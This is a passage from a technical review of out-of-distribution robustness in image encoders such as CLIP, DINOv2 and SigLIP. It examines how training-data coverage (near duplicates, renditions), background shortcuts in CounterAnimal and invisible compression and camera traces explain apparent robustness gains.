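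Effective robustness can be misleading when the "in-distribution" (ID) test comes from a dataset the model did not train on. For example, two narrow models might train on datasets P and Q, each scoring 80% on its own dataset and 68.6% on the other, as the two-model line predicts. If we treat P as the ID test for both, the model trained on Q has an ID accuracy of 68.6%, for which the line predicts 55.8% on Q. It scores 80% on Q, so it appears to have an effective robustness of 24.2 points, even though it trained on Q and has not generalised to anything new.

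CLIP was trained on neither ImageNet nor ObjectNet, but its web data may resemble ObjectNet more than ImageNet does. Some of its 39.7-point lead on ObjectNet may therefore come from this resemblance rather than from better generalisation, and a tester would need to know what was in the training data to say how much.

### Applying the comparison to newer encoders

The CLIP figures date from 2021, and newer encoders need their own comparison. The first step is to work out what a narrow model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score. For three results from earlier sections, the two-model line gives these thresholds:

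| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, in Janouskova and colleagues' test | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2, linear probe | 86.5% | 77.0% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 79.9% |

A DINOv2 classifier with 76% accuracy on ImageNetV2 would thus have a much higher OOD score than the 2021 CLIP model but no effective robustness. The last two thresholds are less certain than the first because they lie beyond the accuracies of the models used to fit the line. Fitting the line to more models would only partly help, because the most accurate models in Taori and colleagues' list were all trained on extra data and so can't serve as a baseline for narrow models.

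Models that are more accurate on ImageNet also have a smaller expected drop to avoid on ImageNetV2. A model with 88% accuracy on ImageNet is expected to lose about nine points, compared with twelve for a model at 76.2%. To compare models of different generations, a tester can report the share of the expected drop that each one avoids. Zero-shot CLIP avoids 6.0 of 12.1 points, or about half.

How an encoder is turned into a classifier matters as much as the encoder itself. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images without text, so their ImageNet scores usually come from a linear probe trained on ImageNet labels. Comparing such a score with a zero-shot result from SigLIP2 would mix the effect of the encoder with the effect of training on those labels. In Radford and colleagues' tests, the same CLIP encoder had an effective robustness of 6.0 points on ImageNetV2 without the labels and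 about 0.4 with a probe trained on them. A fair comparison would use the same kind of probe on both encoders. ImageNet is also more similar to DINOv2's pretraining data than to CLIP's, because DINOv2's data include ImageNet and pictures chosen to resemble it.

Multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words, have no fixed list of classes, so the tester has to supply one in the prompt. The in-distribution and OOD tests need the same list, because choosing among 113 names is easier than choosing among 1,000. They also need the same rule for deciding which answers count as correct. Otherwise a model could appear above the line only because its OOD test offered fewer wrong answers.

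## Finding out how much of the advantage is training-data coverage

On ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as drawings, zero-shot CLIP scored 88.9%, while a narrow classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-101, scored 37.7%. CLIP's score could be the same whether it learned a concept of "cow" from photographs that also works on drawings or learned to recognise drawn cows from drawn cows in its training data.

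The difference hardly matters for sorting pictures from the web, because most of them will be in styles the model trained on. It matters to a hospital with a new type of scanner, which needs a model that generalises beyond the kinds of image it trained on.

Researchers can investigate how much of the advantage comes from training-data coverage by removing images from the training set and retraining the model. OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million image–text pairs, so these experiments use models trained with CLIP's method on public collections such as LAION and YFCC.

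### Ruling out other parts of the recipe

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the text used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images.

To test the effect of text in training, the researchers needed images with both class labels and ordinary captions. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. About 94% of these captions contain the name of the class. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels. The two models were about equally robust for their accuracy, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's models.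 Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder made the caption model more accurate, but no more robust for its accuracy.

These models were weak (the caption model scored 31.5% on ImageNet), so Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. The dataset was 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC. They started with an encoder trained by SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches two altered versions of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions had close scores, 37.9% and 19.9%, and similar effective robustness.

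In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only because they lowered accuracy. Random guessing can also raise effective robustness this way. Suppose that a narrow model scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.1% on ImageNetV2, which puts it exactly on the two-model line from the previous section. If it answers at random on half of the images, its accuracies fall to about 38.1% and 32.1%. The line predicts only 28.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 38.1% on ImageNet, so the model appears to gain about 3.5 points of effective robustness.

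The contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Several image-only methods of this type, trained on ImageNet, had little or no effective robustness.

That left the kinds of images in the training data as the remaining explanation. Ruling out the other explanations does not show which property of the images matters. Web data might help because its photographs are more varied, or because it includes sketches and paintings, which also appear in the tests.

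### Removing near copies of the test images

The crudest form of coverage is sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near copies of test images. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested for it by using a CLIP encoder to find and remove test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC, part of which was in CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized-ImageNet. They conclude that overlap may account for at least part of CLIP's robustness on natural photographs.

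This is weak evidence, and Wang and colleagues call it an initial attempt. A test photograph with a close match on Flickr probably shows a common object from a typical view, so removing such photographs may leave a harder test. Running a narrow ImageNet classifier on the remaining images would help check this, because its accuracy should also fall if they are harder.

Cleaning the training data avoids the problem, because the test stays the same. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this with LAION-200M, a version of LAION's 400 million pairs with most duplicates removed. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP representations, which reflects both content and style. By this measure, 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch had a near duplicate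 in LAION's 400 million pairs, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.

A CLIP model classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest image in its training set, LAION, had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. This correlation suggests that similar training images matter a great deal, but sketches with no close match may also be unusual drawings that are harder to recognise.

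To measure the effect directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made LAION no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image t, they found its closest match among ImageNet's training images:

s(t) = max similarity(t, x) over all ImageNet training images x

They then removed every LAION image z with

similarity(t, z) > s(t)

for any test image t. Suppose that a test image is a sketch of a cat and its closest ImageNet image has a similarity of 0.6. A LAION sketch of the same cat at 0.9 has to go, but a sketch of a horse at 0.5 can stay. The researchers also added ImageNet's own training images to LAION, so that both datasets had the same nearest similarity to each test image, and trained a new CLIP model on each cleaned set.

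| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Cleaned for ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Cleaned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Cleaned for ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
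| Cleaned for six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet Sketch fell by 5.4 points when the researchers removed the training images most similar to that test set. A narrow model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP's lead shrank from roughly 36 points to 31. The removed images therefore account for about 15% of the original lead.

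The rest of the advantage could still come from coverage. The cleaning removed a sketch only if it was closer to some test image than any ImageNet photograph was, so millions of other sketches remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that they did not measure true out-of-distribution performance. They leave open whether a model trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can recognise a sketch of a dog.

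### Removing a whole kind of image

Domain contamination is the broader problem of training data containing other images of the kind or style the test was meant to hold out, even if none resembles a particular test image. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, they found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% (about 12 million images) of the training set cleaned for six test sets, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

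Removing all renditions from LAION requires a program that can recognise them. The researchers built one as follows:

1. They defined the two kinds of image by texture. A photograph or realistic computer image that preserves fine texture counts as natural, and a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. Images with elements of both, or of neither, count as ambiguous.
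2. One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label agreed with the original 93% of the time.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images to sort images into the three categories. For renditions, they used a separate classifier based on the ratio of two estimated probabilities.
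4. They set both classifiers to a precision of 98% on validation images, which means that 98% of the images a classifier selected belonged to the category. Such a strict setting misses many images. The recall, or share of the category that a classifier finds, was 41% for natural images and 35% for renditions.

The classifier selected about 57 million natural images, which form LAION-Natural, and about 16 million renditions, which form LAION-Rendition. The remaining 64% of LAION-200M went into neither set.

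The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way, because these also mixed natural images with renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. A model trained only on photographs can classify the photographs in a rendition test, which inflates its score. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests and 17.8% on the cleaned ones.

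The main experiment compared CLIP models of the same architecture, trained from scratch on sets of about 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, which include five sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
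| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none, although it was slightly more accurate on photographs. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy.

### From the accuracies to the conclusion

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain contamination contributes substantially to CLIP's performance on renditions. The argument depends on four premises:

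- LAION-Natural contains few renditions.
- The missing renditions caused the fall in accuracy, and not some other difference between the training sets.
- The cleaned tests measure how well a model recognises renditions.
- Larger CLIP models trained on more data depend on renditions in the same way.

Between one and three million of the 57 million images in LAION-Natural may not be clear photographs, since the classifier's precision was 98% on the validation images and 95% on a separate test set. Any renditions among them would help the model and make the effect of coverage look smaller than it is. A CLIP model trained on no renditions might score below 17.8%.

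The ambiguous images are a more serious concern for the comparison with the random sample. LAION-Natural lacks both ambiguous images and renditions, and a photograph with a drawing in it could help a model connect photographs with drawings. But a model trained on the mixed set with 13 million renditions, which also lacks ambiguous images, reached 40.8%, so clear renditions are enough to explain the recovery.

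The number of renditions in the random sample also fits this explanation. The strict classifier selected 7.9% of LAION-200M as renditions, but it found only 35% of the renditions in the validation set. Correcting for this gives a true share of about 22%, or 12 to 13 million in a random sample of 57 million. The mixed set had nearly the same number of renditions and nearly the same accuracy. The researchers estimate the share at between 7.9% and 13.9%, but 26% of the 19,000 random images they labelled by hand were renditions.

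The training sets may also contain different objects. Some things appear on the web mainly as drawings, so removing renditions may remove most examples of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this difference, but it probably explains little of the result. The model trained on LAION-Natural did at least as well on photographs as the other models, and it should have done worse if the filtering had removed many classes.

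The mixed sets leave one objection unanswered. The strict classifier kept the natural images it was most confident about and discarded more than half. Photographs of road signs or plastic toys have little fine texture, so they might teach a model to recognise objects by shape. If the classifier discarded many such photographs, a model trained on all of LAION's photographs could score above 17.8% on drawings.

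The cleaned tests have a similar problem because they contain only images that were easy for the classifiers to sort, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847. The result therefore applies to clear renditions, and a model trained on photographs will do better on borderline ones. This does not weaken the conclusion much, because the gap on the original tests was also large, at 22.0% against 40.7%.

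The effect of scale is the least certain part. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Each time, on most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on a random sample. If this ratio also held for OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on seven times as many images as the largest of these sets, CLIP's accuracy would fall from 88.9% to about 36% on ImageNet-R and from 60.2% to about 24% on ImageNet Sketch. The ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and 25.2%, so nearly all of CLIP's lead on renditions would disappear. This is only a rough illustration, because a ratio that is stable at low accuracy may change as a model approaches 100%.

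All the CLIP models in the experiment also had the same architecture, a small vision transformer called ViT-B/32. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other architectures to behave similarly, because Fang and colleagues and Miller and colleagues found that effective robustness depends much more on the training data than on the architecture. Those findings are reasonable indirect evidence, but neither study removed a whole domain from web-scale data.

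The results also give a rough lower limit on the share of the lead that comes from coverage. Without renditions in the training data, accuracy was 21.8 points lower than the random-sample model's 39.6%, a drop of 55%. A narrow model would also get some of these images right, so the lead over it is less than 39.6 points, and 21.8 points is more than 55% of that lead. If the narrow model scored 10%, for example, the lead would be 29.6 points and the share would be 74%. This limit applies only to these seven tests at this scale.

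Training on photographs helps a little with renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them, which suggests that some features carry over. The paper gives two different ranges for the best ratio of renditions to photographs, 1:3 to 1:1 in the text and 1:1 to 3:1 in a figure caption, so its advice on mixing them needs checking against the plotted data before use.

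### The advantage on photographs

Renditions don't explain CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs. Models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on LAION-200M. Near copies don't explain the advantage on ObjectNet either, since removing the closest LAION images only lowered accuracy there from 44.0% to 43.7%.

A less obvious kind of coverage may still explain the advantage. ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions and places, and web photographs probably include many chairs lying on their sides and hammers left on beds. Filters that remove near copies of the test images or drawings would leave these photographs in the training data. To test their effect, researchers would have to remove all photographs of objects in unusual positions, which is harder than removing drawings because the category has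 no clear boundary. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2023 for ImageNet-A, whose images have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

The LAION-Natural result therefore supports the paper's remark that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of OOD generalisation, but only for renditions. For photographs, CLIP models keep an advantage that researchers have not yet traced to a particular part of the training data.

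### Feature contamination as another explanation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that data leakage cannot explain why pretrained models generalise better. (The title refers to something that happens inside a network, not to contaminated data.) They trained new "student" encoders to reproduce the representations of pretrained encoders such as CLIP, and fitted a linear probe to each. The students did about as well as their teachers on in-distribution tests, but on the ImageNet-based shifts they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between narrow models and the teachers. They did even worse on camera-trap pictures and on DomainNet, which contains both photographs and renditions.

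The researchers considered whether the teachers did better because their pretraining data included images like those in the tests. They rejected this explanation because CLIP stayed robust in the 2023 experiment. But that experiment removed only the closest matches and left millions of renditions in the training data, so it cannot rule out domain contamination. If coverage were the explanation, we would expect the students to fail, because a student that has only copied CLIP's representations of photographs was given no information about how CLIP represents drawings.

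Zhang and colleagues also argue that spurious correlations should affect students and teachers alike because both use the same representations, but this does not seem to follow. If every cow in the student's training images stands on grass, the student can learn to produce much of the teacher's "cow" representation from the grass, even if the teacher recognises the cow itself.

Their own explanation is that networks learn background features even when these say nothing about the label. Consider a neuron that contributes to the answer "cow", and let z be the strength of some background feature. During training, the neuron's weight on this feature grows in proportion to the average of

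(+1 for cows, −1 for other animals) × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not) × z

Suppose that cows and other animals are equally common, that z averages 0.5 for both, and that it is independent of whether the neuron is active. If the neuron is active for half of each group, the two contributions cancel. But if training has made it active for 90% of cows and 10% of other animals, the average is

½ × 0.9 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2

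The neuron therefore gains weight on the background feature even though that feature does not predict the label. If the feature later disappears or reverses, the neuron's input drops, and the neuron may fail to respond to a clearly visible cow. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units but not in the corresponding linear network. Their visualisations and measurements of neurons' activity in deep networks are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

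This mechanism may explain why coverage is necessary. Nearly every image in LAION-Natural has photographic texture, so the presence of that texture cannot predict the class. Neurons that respond to cows could still come to depend on it and respond less to a drawing of one. Training on drawings would then reduce this dependence. Zhang and colleagues similarly conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that diverse pretraining keeps the uncorrelated features but represents them in a way that interferes less with the core features.

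### How often a concept appears in training

The experiments with renditions are about coverage of a style, but a model may also have trained on many pictures of one object and few of another. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares zero-shot accuracy on a concept with the number of times that concept appears in the pretraining data. The relationship is roughly log-linear:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of appearances)

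Each tenfold increase in appearances thus adds the same number of points of accuracy. If b were 5 points, raising accuracy by 5 points would take 9,000 extra examples for a concept with 1,000, and 90,000 for one with 10,000. The main analysis leaves out concepts that never appear. In a separate analysis that includes them, average accuracy is significantly lower on these concepts than on the others.

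These results suggest that "zero-shot" is misleading if it implies that the concept was absent from the training data, which may include thousands of captioned pictures of it. A good average score can also hide poor results on rare classes. Anyone using CLIP to identify fungi, for example, should check accuracy on rare species separately.

The relationship is a correlation, however, and common concepts may also be easier to recognise. Dogs are common on the web and look distinctive, while an obscure fungus may look almost the same as its relatives. Researchers could measure the effect of frequency directly by removing some of a concept's pictures and retraining the model, as the LAION experiments did with renditions.

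### Tests built to lie outside web data

Retraining a model with part of its data removed takes a lot of computing. The 28 or so CLIP models in the 2024 experiments took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and they were small by current standards. The alternative is to test the existing model on images that its training data are unlikely to contain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues for harder tests of this kind for CLIP and similar models.

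One way to test this is with artificially altered images. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models were less accurate than narrow models of the same architecture on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and they suspect that the pretraining data lacked images like these. But lower scores were to be expected, because the CLIP models were also less accurate on ImageNet itself (59.9% against 76.1% for the ResNet-50 versions). The researchers describe the effective robustness of the two kinds of model as comparable. CLIP therefore had no clear advantage on these images, whereas it had a large one on renditions. This pattern fits the coverage explanation, though not perfectly, because web photographs contain plenty of the blur and compression found in ImageNet-C.

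*LAION-C* (2025) is an out-of-distribution benchmark designed for models trained on web-scale data. *LAION-C* also tested people in a psychophysics laboratory. The human results matter here because a strange enough distortion can destroy the information needed to recognise an object. If people can still name the object and a model cannot, the model has failed to use information that is still in the image.

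It is hard to prove that a kind of image is missing from web data. If a researcher inspects 1,000 random training images and finds none of that kind, the 95% upper limit on its share is about 0.3%, which would still allow 1.2 million such images in a collection of 400 million. A search with a specially trained classifier can find rarer images, but only if the data are public. If the developer has not released the data, a tester can photograph or draw new objects after training has ended. The training data then cannot contain copies of the test images, but may still contain images of the same kind.

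## Finding the shortcuts that pretrained models learn

Web-scale training data probably includes cows on beaches and in drawings, so a model trained on it should depend less on the regularities of ImageNet than a narrow classifier does. But web images have their own regularities, such as the snow in most photographs of polar bears and the long lenses that tend to be used to photograph football matches. Researchers designed many robustness tests to expose the shortcuts of ImageNet models, so a pretrained model can pass those tests while relying on other shortcuts.

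### Backgrounds in CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal around the failures of a CLIP model:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet and collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife.
2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear photographs by hand.
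3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
4. They ran a small CLIP model trained on LAION's 400 million pairs, and kept the animals for which its zero-shot accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy supplied the "easy" photographs and the one with the lowest supplied the "hard" ones.

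The result is based on 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. Its overall accuracy was 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones.

Step 4 exaggerates this gap, because the best and worst of several measured accuracies differ partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 70% on each of four backgrounds, and each were tested with 100 photographs, the best and worst measured accuracies would differ by about 9 points on average. Other models would show part of the same gap, because photographs that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Chance alone can't explain a drop of 30 points. CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data lost 22 to 24 points.

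The animal's pose can also change with the background. A vulture usually has its wings spread in the sky and folded in a tree. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds alone can't account for the gaps in CounterAnimal.

Narrow classifiers did worse on the hard photographs too. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in this test set. The table pairs models that had nearly the same accuracy on the easy photographs.

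| Model and training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |

In these pairs, the CLIP model scored between 0.1 and 4.7 points lower than the other model on the hard photographs. Most of the drop is therefore common to both kinds of model.

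Even that extra loss is hard to interpret, because CounterAnimal used a CLIP model's mistakes to identify hard photographs, just as ImageNet-A had used a ResNet-50's mistakes, which favoured CLIP. Neither test can show which kind of model relies less on spurious features in general. CounterAnimal does show that CLIP models lose accuracy when animals appear in less common but plausible places. Showing directly that they use the background would require testing the same animal on both backgrounds, as in a background-swap test.

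More data from the same kind of source hardly helped. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP lost 20.9 points when trained on LAION's 400 million pairs and 20.0 when trained on two billion. Larger models lost less, and the largest one trained on the two billion pairs lost 10.6 points. Some of that improvement would be expected from any more accurate model, since the drop also shrank among ImageNet models, from 20.3 points for AlexNet to 7.7 for ConvNeXt-L.

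Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, which connects a CLIP encoder to a language model, with 20 possible names per picture. Its accuracy fell 10.0 points from 40.1%, so it lost about a quarter of its correct answers, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost less than a fifth. The comparison is rough because the paper lists identical CLIP scores for 20 and for 1,000 possible names, and one set is probably a copying mistake.

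### Why captions do not prevent the shortcut

A caption usually names the animal and not the snow, so one might expect training on captions to favour the animal. Wang and colleagues prove that it need not. In their simplified model, each image has a core feature with mean ±1 and standard deviation σ_c, and a spurious feature with mean ±μ and standard deviation σ_s. The spurious feature matches the class with a probability p close to 1. They train linear encoders with a simplified version of CLIP's loss. For a large training set, the zero-shot error on images where the spurious feature points to the wrong class is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where

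κ = (σ_c² + 2 − 2μp) / √( (1 + σ_c²)²σ_c² + (2μp − 1)²σ_s² )

With σ_c = 1, σ_s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p ≈ 1, κ = −1/2.5 = −0.4, and the model misclassifies at least 66% of images where the spurious feature points to the wrong class. A matching bound guarantees at least 98% accuracy where it points to the right class. Placing snow close to the words "polar bear" helps the model match images with captions, so training strengthens that link even though no caption mentions snow.

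The proof applies only when the correlation is nearly perfect and the spurious feature is strong compared with the core one. Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures whose background colour matched the class about 80% of the time. Using CLIP's own objective gave no meaningful gain in robustness over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions included the background colour.

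*From What to How* (2025) looks for CLIP's shortcuts by identifying components of the model that contribute unusually strongly to confident predictions of a class, then having people inspect what activates those components. The method found more than 220 failure cases, including ambiguous names ("crane" the bird and the machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image and spurious visual features. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at separating real members of a class from images with only the spurious feature, but it was much worse with ambiguous names and text in the image.

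That seems to contradict CounterAnimal, but the test images included 50 spurious features that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, which again makes the test harder for models trained on ImageNet labels. The problems with names and text are specific to classifiers that match images to words, and a narrow classifier has no text encoder that could confuse two meanings of "crane".

### Traces of the camera and the file

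Anyone looking at the images can see backgrounds and written words, but other cues, such as traces of image processing, are almost invisible. JPEG compression discards fine detail in small blocks, resizing blurs or sharpens edges, and each camera processes its pictures differently.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 encoders for traces of how images were acquired and processed. The encoders fall into three groups: those trained on images with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP; those trained on ImageNet labels; and self-supervised ones, such as DINOv2.

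To test whether the traces were present, the researchers gave each ImageNet picture a random compression setting and trained a linear probe to predict it. Because the settings were random, the object in a picture gave no information about its compression. Chance accuracy with six settings is 17%. The best encoders trained with text exceeded 80% for compression, and also for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing.

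Nobody can randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph, so the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs that still had their camera records. They then masked the central 90% of each picture, which reduced object recognition almost to chance. For most encoders trained with text, a probe could use the remaining border to distinguish phones from other cameras with over 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. No photographer appeared in both the training and the test pictures, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a photographer's style.

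Like G-AUDIT's detectability scores, these probes establish only that the information is present, not that a classifier uses it.

### Measuring how far the traces distract a model

Ramos and colleagues measured how much compression affected nearest-neighbour classification. This method gives a test image the most common class among the training images whose representations are most similar to its own. The researchers left the objects unchanged and varied only which training images had the same compression as the test image.

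An invented example shows why this works. Suppose when all the images have the same compression, a test picture of a cow has a similarity of 0.70 to the most similar cow picture and 0.67 to the most similar horse picture. Suppose also that a difference in compression lowers similarity by 0.05.

| Training images with the test image's compression | Nearest cow | Nearest horse | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
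| All | 0.70 | 0.67 | Cow |
| None | 0.65 | 0.62 | Cow |
| Only the cows | 0.70 | 0.62 | Cow |
| Only the horses | 0.65 | 0.67 | Horse |

An ordinary robustness test compares the first two rows and would show no problem, because the change in compression affects cows and horses equally. The problem appears only when compression is associated with the class. In the real experiment, too, accuracy was typically slightly below the baseline when all the training images had a different compression from the test image. For some encoders, it changed much more when the test image shared its compression with only the training images of the right class or only those of the wrong ones.

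Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, turn this into a distraction score:

distraction = | accuracy when only the right class shares the processing − accuracy when only the wrong classes share it |

A model that ignores how an image was processed scores zero. Ramos and colleagues found the largest effects in encoders trained with text, followed by some trained on ImageNet labels, mainly ConvNeXt models. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected. Compression had the strongest influence, and the interpolation method used in resizing had almost none.

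Because only the processing changes, this is good evidence that processing affects the prediction. The setup is extreme, though, because it required a separate training set for each test image. Nearest-neighbour classification also uses the whole representation, whereas a linear probe can learn to give compression traces no weight. The traces might therefore affect predictions less if the same encoder were used with a different classifier. Neither study measures the effect on zero-shot classification this way.

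In a test with real cameras, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a phone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to pick out the other photograph of the same subject from a set of candidates. This was harder when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. A model that succeeded almost every time with wrong candidates from the other type could fall below 85% with ones from the same type. The distraction score for this test is the difference between the two success rates.

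This test uses natural photographs, so it shows that camera type can affect a search for similar pictures in practice. It can't show that the cause is invisible, because phones and older cameras may also differ in colour and contrast. The test also covers only finding near-duplicates, not naming objects.

### Tracing the sensitivity to the training data

Stojnić and colleagues suspected encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict the label or caption during training. They measured the association between class and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded more of the traces, which also interfered more with their results.

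This is weak evidence by itself. The two datasets also differ in size and classes, and the training procedures were not quite identical. Both values are close to what chance would produce with so many classes. With 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, an unrelated attribute would give a V of about √(999/1,280,000) = 0.03. For the roughly 14 million images and 21,800 classes of ImageNet-21k, it would be about 0.04. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the real associations are smaller than reported, although the value for ImageNet-21k still exceeds its chance level by more.

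The controlled experiment is much stronger. The researchers combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour to define 22 compression labels, and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's label with a chosen probability and a random label otherwise. Cramér's V was roughly equal to that probability, so they could set the association between class and compression anywhere from 0 to 1 and train a new ResNet-50 for each setting.

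When compression was unrelated to the class, a probe could predict it only slightly better than chance. As the association grew, the networks encoded compression better and became more distracted by it. With strong associations, they became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images recompressed to have the same association between compression and class. This is the pattern expected from a shortcut, and other differences between datasets can't explain it because the researchers created the association themselves.

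The shortcut worked only in combination with visible features. About 45 classes shared each compression label, so a classifier using compression alone would be right about 2% of the time. The networks could use compression to rule out most of the wrong classes, then use visible features to choose among the rest.

Training on compression labels also made the networks better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture. They seem to have learned to keep fine pixel-level detail in general. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, a probe's accuracy at reading the compression peaked in the middle layers, but in a network trained with a strong association, it kept rising through the deeper layers.

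To check this for training with captions, Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million LAION images with camera metadata and grouped their captions into 6,238 topics. They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images with different associations between topic and camera settings, then trained encoders from scratch on each subset, using CLIP's loss.

| Subset | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
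| Stronger | Only the 40 commonest topics for each combination of camera settings | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | Equal numbers from each topic within a combination of settings | 0.166 |

The stronger association consistently gave a higher distraction score, and the weaker one tended to give a lower one. Probes for the traces gave less clear results. Here, the amount of information in the representation was a poor guide to how much it influenced the answer.

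The LAION experiment is less controlled than the compression experiment, because selecting images by topic and camera settings also changes which pictures the model is given. The values of V can't be compared with those for ImageNet, since the tables have very different numbers of categories.

### Why augmentation reduces the sensitivity

During DINOv2's training, random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion make the student's and teacher's crops of a picture look different. Blur may erase a compression trace from one crop, so the trace is an unreliable way to match the two. CLIP's usual training doesn't alter images so strongly, so the trace survives and can help match an image to its caption.

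The supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* tests the effect of augmentation directly by training a CLIP model on 15 million captioned photographs with and without DINOv2's colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. These augmentations greatly reduced how strongly the model encoded image processing and how much that processing influenced classification. Their effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP is trained without heavy augmentation yet encodes fewer traces than other models trained with text.

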